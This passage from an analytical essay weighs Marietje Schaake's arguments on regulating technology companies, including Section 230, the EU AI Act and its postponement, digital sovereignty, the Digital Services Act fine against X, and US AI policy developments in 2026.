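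Zingales objected to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and asked why Schaake had not made it the centrepiece of her book. Under this 1996 American law, a platform is generally not legally responsible for what its users post. Fox News had no such protection when it broadcast false claims that Dominion's voting machines had rigged the 2020 election. Dominion sued for defamation, and in 2023 Fox paid $787.5 million to settle. A social network whose users made the same claims would normally owe nothing.

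She said the American debate about speech was stuck, partly because of the First Amendment, and that discrimination and procurement were more promising topics. She was willing to consider liability, but somebody still has to decide, through public rulemaking, when a company is liable. Companies already decide what people may say about Gaza, under terms that change all the time.

She is right about rulemaking, as Section 230 shows, because a majority in Congress wrote the exemption. Legislators can also create liability. In October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* (2026) reports that the jury had found 43.9 million privacy violations and that the original total was $219.5 billion,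 which works out at $5,000 per violation. Liability on that scale can deter a company, but the order relied on a state consumer-protection law that elected legislators had passed, and it came more than eight years after the scandal broke.

Schaake did not answer the point about minorities. She could have said that democracies also have constitutions and courts to restrain majorities, and elsewhere she praises EU law for resting on fundamental rights. She could also have replied that if platforms could be sued for what users post, cautious ones would delete anything controversial, and the pro-Palestinian posts Zingales wanted to protect would be among the first removed. Dominion was also a company with expensive lawyers and a measurable loss, whereas a lie about vaccines may injure thousands of people without giving any of them a case.

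Her position on Section 230 is vague. She told Futurepolis that rewriting it makes sense, with lighter duties for small companies and non-profits such as Wikipedia, but she didn't say what the large platforms should be liable for.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

Schaake has two replies to the industry's usual objection that regulation stifles innovation. She told GZERO that regulation can produce innovation, as sustainability goals did with electric cars. She also says that innovation isn't the highest goal. In Just Security's *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*, she said she would love to hear political leaders admit that regulation must sometimes curb innovation to protect civil liberties, national security and the rule of law.

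The electric car example shows that a target can steer research towards something the public wants, but not that a rule delaying a product's release can do the same. In a later interview with the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Carducci's *From currency to defence, from rights to politics*, Schaake added that digital platforms exist thanks to rules limiting their liability. That is true, but those rules freed companies from a duty, so the example supports the lobbyists' argument better than hers.

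Zingales claimed that Europe relied on precaution and America on liability, and that Europe has innovated much less over the past twenty or thirty years. Schaake did not dispute this on the podcast, but she answered it well when she told Futurepolis that Europe lacked a Silicon Valley long before it had much technology regulation. She blamed scarce capital, many languages and national rules that differ too much, and cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

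Draghi does call for more investment and integration, but he also blames regulation, counting around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. There is direct evidence of harm in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The study found that the privacy law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the months after it took effect.

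This is evidence against the idea that regulation is harmless, but it doesn't establish what Zingales claimed. The GDPR applies to any app offered to Europeans, including American ones, so it can't easily explain why Europe trails America, and it took effect only in 2018. It also isn't the kind of precautionary law he had in mind, since it doesn't generally require companies to prove a product safe before launching it. Schaake is probably right about why Europe fell behind, and Zingales is right that rules can greatly reduce innovation. Her answer to him therefore depends on her second reply, that "innovation may have to suffer a little." That reply is honest, and I think it is defensible in the case of Clearview, but she doesn't say how much lost innovation would be too much.

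### The pressure of investors

McLean said that the market was a third force alongside governments and companies, always pushing for more immediate profit and not accountable to voters. Schaake replied that her whole book criticized the fact that this is the bottom line. After Schaake left, McLean said she didn't like that answer because it doesn't explain how to change the incentives.

McLean was right about the reply, but the remedies contain a better one. Investors don't have to become public-spirited if companies lose contracts for discrimination and negligence, or pay fines that exceed what they gained by breaking the law. Schaake told Carducci that companies now treat fines as a fairly harmless extra cost, which is an argument for larger ones. She also mentioned that European pension funds invest heavily in American technology companies. Some of the pressure McLean described therefore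 comes from the savings of the citizens Schaake wants to protect, and those citizens would bear part of the cost of stricter rules.

### Experts or citizens

After Schaake left, Zingales made another criticism. He contrasted her with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who encourages parents to keep smartphones and social media away from their children. Zingales said Haidt's approach comes from below, while Schaake trusts experts and agencies, which industry can easily capture, unlike angry parents. McLean partly disagreed because she had found Schaake more open to change from below in conversation than in the book.

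Schaake had no chance to reply, but in another interview she told Future Hindsight that the responsibility lies with governments, because no individual can outsmart a company's lawyers and designers. She told Carducci that citizens must demand a vision from politicians and that a movement is growing, "but politicians must lead".

Zingales is right about regulatory capture, and Schaake's plan to give regulators more discretion increases that risk. A technology service for parliament would also need protection from the industry that employs most of the experts. Still, parents can take away a phone because they can see it, but they can't inspect the software that rejects their job application or remove their faces from Clearview's database. Even successful movements tend to need an agency to enforce what they win. In Australia, parents campaigned for a ban on social media accounts for children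 under 16, parliament passed one in 2024, and a government regulator now enforces it.

### Which rules?

Alix Dunn, who admires the book, said on Computer Says Maybe that the people who want to regulate technology companies had not done a great job of identifying which rules to pass. She also asked how a messy and populist democracy could produce good regulation.

Schaake answered by citing the principles of non-discrimination, competition, transparency and accountability. She added that rules needn't be perfect at the start. Europe would have an AI Act and the United States would not, so she said people could compare the results and correct the law. She also thinks critics examine every new proposal closely but hardly examine the status quo.

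This is a persuasive defence of passing imperfect laws, and it follows from her argument about reversibility, but it doesn't fully answer Dunn. Some of Schaake's proposals, such as making data-centre builders identify themselves, are ready to draft. Others leave difficult details unsettled. Legislators writing a three-strikes law would have to define a strike, settle whether one breach affecting a million people counts the same as a minor one, and decide what happens to a hospital whose only supplier gets a third strike.

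## Which governments could exercise the control

Even well-drafted rules need a government that will enforce them against some of the world's richest companies. In 2024 Schaake still hoped that both the United States and the European Union would do so. By 2025 she had given up on the US government and was worried about the EU.

### Washington before Trump's return

Schaake expected little from Congress. In September 2024 she told Hendrix that Joe Biden had a stronger vision for curbing big technology companies than any earlier president, but that Congress was too divided to act on it. But she thought foreigners underestimated American courts, state legislatures and federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Besides the spyware order, she admired Biden's executive order on AI, which she thought went as far as existing law allowed.

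Schaake's hopes for the agencies were the first to be disappointed. Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office and replaced the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, whom Schaake had praised. The courts have a mixed record. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which Schaake had cited as a merger that regulators should have stopped. But New Mexico's $25 billion order against Meta supports her faith in both courts and states.

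### The AI Act

In January 2024, weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Schaake explained on Future Hindsight that the law mostly regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that riskier uses carry heavier duties. The first two examples below are hers.

| Risk level | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social credit scoring | Nobody may do it |
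| High | Software that scans job applicants' CVs | Risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be told that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and sets duties according to what a model can do, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Schaake later chaired one of the groups that wrote this chapter's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Early in 2025 she told the Danish magazine FARSIGHT, in *The Tech Coup* (2025), that AI companies felt emboldened and would not help create or respect legal boundaries. This was too pessimistic, because although Meta refused to sign the code, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. By October she was citing American support for the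 code as a sign that companies would obey European law to keep European customers.

Schaake liked the act's board of national experts, who are supposed to spot new uses of AI as they appear. She was less confident about enforcement, because the GDPR had disappointed her. She told Hendrix that the EU's laws were "patchy", that companies might exploit the gaps between them, and that it would take five to ten years to know whether Europe had turned things around. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes one such gap, which is that the Digital Services Act covers harm from AI on platforms but not from standalone chatbots. Schaake is a fellow there, so the think tank's analysis is not independent support for her view.

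The EU then postponed the central part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU left other parts in place. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The amendment also bans AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse, starting on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

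CV-scanning software, Schaake's own example, is in the postponed group, so the comparison she hoped to make between European and American rules can't begin for that software until the end of 2027. Her five-to-ten-year range begins in 2029, only a year after the last duties start, so a verdict by then looks unlikely.

The delay also counts against one of Schaake's remedies, principle-based law. The act is close to this model because it states its high-risk requirements broadly and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which were not ready on time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have these standards and guidelines before the duties began. Critics disagree about what should have happened instead. Civil society groups saw the original proposal as a major rollback, as Jahangir (2025) reported in *What Is Europe Trying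 to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?*, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much and that Brussels only gave itself more time.

### The United Nations and India

The UN advisory body on which Schaake sat published its final report in September 2024. She told GZERO soon afterwards that global governance of AI was where the UN could contribute most, but that neither the EU nor the US wanted it, because both preferred to keep their freedom of action. She was right about the US. A year later, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The EU supported a new UN scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can bind anyone, so supporting them did not limit the EU's freedom of action.

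By 2025 Schaake was more impatient. She told Dunn that insisting on global solutions had been a way of saying "it's never gonna happen", and that like-minded governments should go ahead together.

Zingales had already proposed on Capitalisn't that Europe and India act together. He argued that they are the largest group of people and income that neither American nor Chinese technology companies have fully captured. They could act as a consumers' union and set conditions for anyone who wanted to sell to them. But he questioned how democratic India is and whether the US could stop Europe from acting by winning over two member states.

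Schaake called the idea very interesting and said the pair could drive a wider democratic coalition, though some people in both places have "very different agendas". She was less worried about European unity, because vetoes mainly affect foreign policy. That answers his second doubt well, because member states usually pass single-market laws by qualified majority, and at least four of them are needed to block one.

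His first doubt is a bigger problem for her version of the plan than for his. A consumers' union only needs members who want better terms, but her coalition needs members committed to democratic values, and India shuts down the internet in parts of the country more often than any other democracy. She had told Hendrix it was unclear where India would end up. An alliance limited to things both sides want, such as access to data or fairer app stores, would be more realistic than one that depends on India's commitment to democratic values.

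### "We've lost the US"

On Computer Says Maybe, Dunn asked how Schaake's model deals with backsliding democracies, and suggested that the US might no longer be a democracy. Schaake called this the key question and said that in her mind "we've lost the US there already". She said the US government had no interest in regulating, had broken its alliance with other democracies and was violating the rule of law.

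Only the last of these is a reason to doubt that the US is a democracy. An elected government may decline to regulate, and Schaake had accepted on Capitalisn't that a future administration might choose to hold platforms less accountable. Her other reasons show that Washington is no longer a useful partner, which is a different problem but still a serious one for her. She had told Future Hindsight that most of these companies are American and that "it's in that jurisdiction that policy matters the most". Other governments can set terms for the products the companies sell abroad but have much less say over how the companies build them.

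Schaake and Dunn both expected the photograph of technology executives in the front row at Trump's inauguration to become historic. Dunn thought the companies would work with any government that helped them make money. Schaake mostly agreed, but couldn't understand why the executives had "gone the extra mile" when they could have stayed away. Her best guess was that they hoped Trump would help them destroy the EU as a regulator, and she called this a huge gamble that would eventually hurt them.

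*How Trump Supercharged the EU's Tech Independence Push* (Pollet, 2026) reported that Trump's threats towards Greenland and his sanctions on international officials had overcome the last resistance to favouring European suppliers. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) also found that American hostility had sped up Europe's push for digital sovereignty, and listed Trump's close ties to technology executives among the causes.

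Schaake objected to DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, on procedural grounds. She said she would fully accept Trump using his majorities to pass laws, because that process has checks, but that he had instead let technology companies decide how to reform the government. She told FARSIGHT that the companies were "using state power to also dismantle the state".

DOGE also exposed a risk in her remedies when it took over the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists. Dunn pointed out that Schaake's book had offered the service as a model. In-house experts make a government less dependent on companies, but they work for whoever runs the government.

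Musk left the government in May 2025 and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. The Wall Street Journal then reported that officials had reviewed the contracts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and found most of them too important to cancel. The government's continued reliance on SpaceX looks much more like the slow dependence Schaake describes in her book than like a coup by the people in the photograph.

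### California

Schaake told Dunn that US states were acting because the federal government wasn't, and that California would be the world's fourth or fifth largest economy if it were a country. She hoped California would cooperate with the EU. She also expected companies to find a patchwork of state laws so inconvenient that they might come to prefer federal rules.

States have regulated AI, as Schaake expected. California now requires developers of the most advanced AI to be transparent, New York requires them to report incidents, and Illinois has passed the first American law requiring independent safety audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026). Schaake was also right that companies would want a single national rule, but many lobbied for one that would replace state laws rather than add to them. Trump ordered his administration to challenge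 state AI laws and cut funding to states that resisted.

California can cooperate with Europe, though it can't sign a treaty. It linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end the arrangement. California and the EU could similarly accept the same safety reports or share information about incidents. Such arrangements couldn't make up for a hostile federal government in a trade dispute.

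### Digital sovereignty and Ukraine's drones

In her interview with Radsch, Schaake complained that European leaders talked about digital sovereignty but did little differently from day to day. She said that European taxpayers were "feeding the monster that's attacking them" through their governments' contracts. She wanted far more investment, new criteria for future contracts and grounds for cancelling existing ones.

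The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy* shows the danger of depending on US technology through the example of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to Microsoft services after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft says it never cut off the court itself. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, so at least this part of the dependence can be ended.

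American companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services to worried European customers. In *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, Schaake (2026) objects that sovereignty is a right of democratic states, not something a company can rent to them. Her suspicion is reasonable, since a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

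Radsch asked whether Europe could realistically have an alternative when American companies dominate everything from cloud computing to app stores. Schaake said nobody could know until Europe had tried. She took inspiration from Ukraine, which few people five years earlier would have expected to lead the world in drones, and pointed out that the EU is far richer.

Ukraine's drone industry is a weak comparison for European cloud computing. Small workshops can assemble drones from cheap commercial parts, many of them Chinese, and soldiers quickly report which designs work. A cloud company needs data centres, years of software development and customers willing to switch. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 per cent of their own cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent. Schaefer (2026), in *How the EU became a digital colony*,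 describes Europe's share of AI computing power as marginal. Ukraine's army also had to buy what Ukrainians could make, whereas a European hospital can still buy the American product. And although Ukraine quickly built the drones it desperately needed, its forces still depend on foreign technology such as Starlink, one of Schaake's own examples of excessive private power.

Schaake described a more modest plan to FARSIGHT, one that is easier to defend. Europe would build a public "stack", meaning the basic software and infrastructure for payments, health care and administration. Private companies would develop it under public rules. She argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models performed well at low cost, had shown that builders need fewer resources than American companies claimed. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so a government can run them on its own machines, where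 the supplier can't switch them off.

Schaake admitted to FARSIGHT that "we will pay a price" for all this. She uses Mario Draghi's report to defend European regulation, but he gives her less support on this point. Meyers (2026), in *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?*, points out that Draghi wanted Europe to make better use of global technologies, and that the EU has since put economic security ahead of growth.

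The European Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package in June 2026. According to Skadden's *Silicon and Strategy* (2026), it includes new laws on cloud computing, AI and chips that could affect public contracts. This is the direction Schaake wanted, but a speaker quoted in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's account saw it as "buying time rather than building walls", because American companies could still take part at the lower levels of sovereignty.

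### Is the Digital Services Act censorship?

Schaake told Radsch that the Trump administration objected most to the Digital Services Act, probably because social media is such a powerful way to influence people. Mark Zuckerberg had said in January 2025 that Europe had ever more laws "institutionalizing censorship". That July, Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee reported that a Commission workshop had treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In December, Vice President JD Vance complained that the EU was about to fine X, Musk's social network, "for not engaging in censorship".

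Schaake replied that the accusations had no basis and that Trump's supporters needed Europe as a "scarecrow". She said the act only makes platforms deal with speech that is already illegal, and doesn't define what people may say. In the US, by contrast, the government was detaining students over critical articles and pressing networks to take comedians off the air, without any clear law.

Her contrast shows hypocrisy, but it doesn't vindicate the European law. She also said that platforms must act when disinformation seriously harms public health or foreign interference threatens elections. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, and because much disinformation is legal, a cautious company may do that by hiding lawful posts. A better defence, which she mentioned only briefly, is that the European duties are written down, so people can challenge them in court.

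The fine that Vance attacked supports Schaake's argument better. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. The violations were misleading "verified" badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and the obstruction of researchers who wanted data. Correcting them did not require X to remove any posts, and the last two concerned the kind of openness Schaake has been asking for since 2023.

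The fine is also some evidence against her worry that the EU would give way under American pressure. She had told Radsch that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had urged a colleague not to discuss a competition case against Google, and that doubts about enforcement were already damaging the laws' credibility. Yet the Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion a month before they spoke, and it then fined X despite Vance's warning. It later postponed the AI Act, but Schaake had heard less American criticism of that law.

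### Washington in 2026

Schaake's position had not softened by May 2026, when she appeared on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026). According to the episode's summary, she believes that, without urgent action, the "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law.

That September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January. Schaake's earlier statement to Radsch that the US was "not participating anymore" in efforts to govern AI now looks too sweeping.

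But the commitments are voluntary, and Schaake had warned on Future Hindsight that such promises leave companies too free to put profit first. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI show that voluntary arrangements can achieve something, though on the companies' terms. Trump still does not share her view of regulation, and Bloomberg (November 2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

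One of Schaake's less noticed predictions has done better. On Capitalisn't, she said that people in national security, more than civil-liberties activists, might speak out decisively for limits on technology companies because they had begun to fear depending on those companies. In October 2026, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force (Washington Examiner, October 2026). This is a step in the direction she predicted, although an intelligence chief may care more about foreign rivals than about citizens' rights.

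Members of Congress have gone further than Trump. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The other two resemble remedies that Schaake discussed in her interviews:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is close to the precaution Schaake wants.
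- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to others. It combines Schaake's demand for outside checks with the liability Zingales preferred.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own rules, and the cooperation with Europe that Schaake hoped for would still be possible. The proposals show that she was wrong to give up on American lawmakers in 2025. But none of them is law, and her low expectations of Congress in 2024 have so far proved correct.
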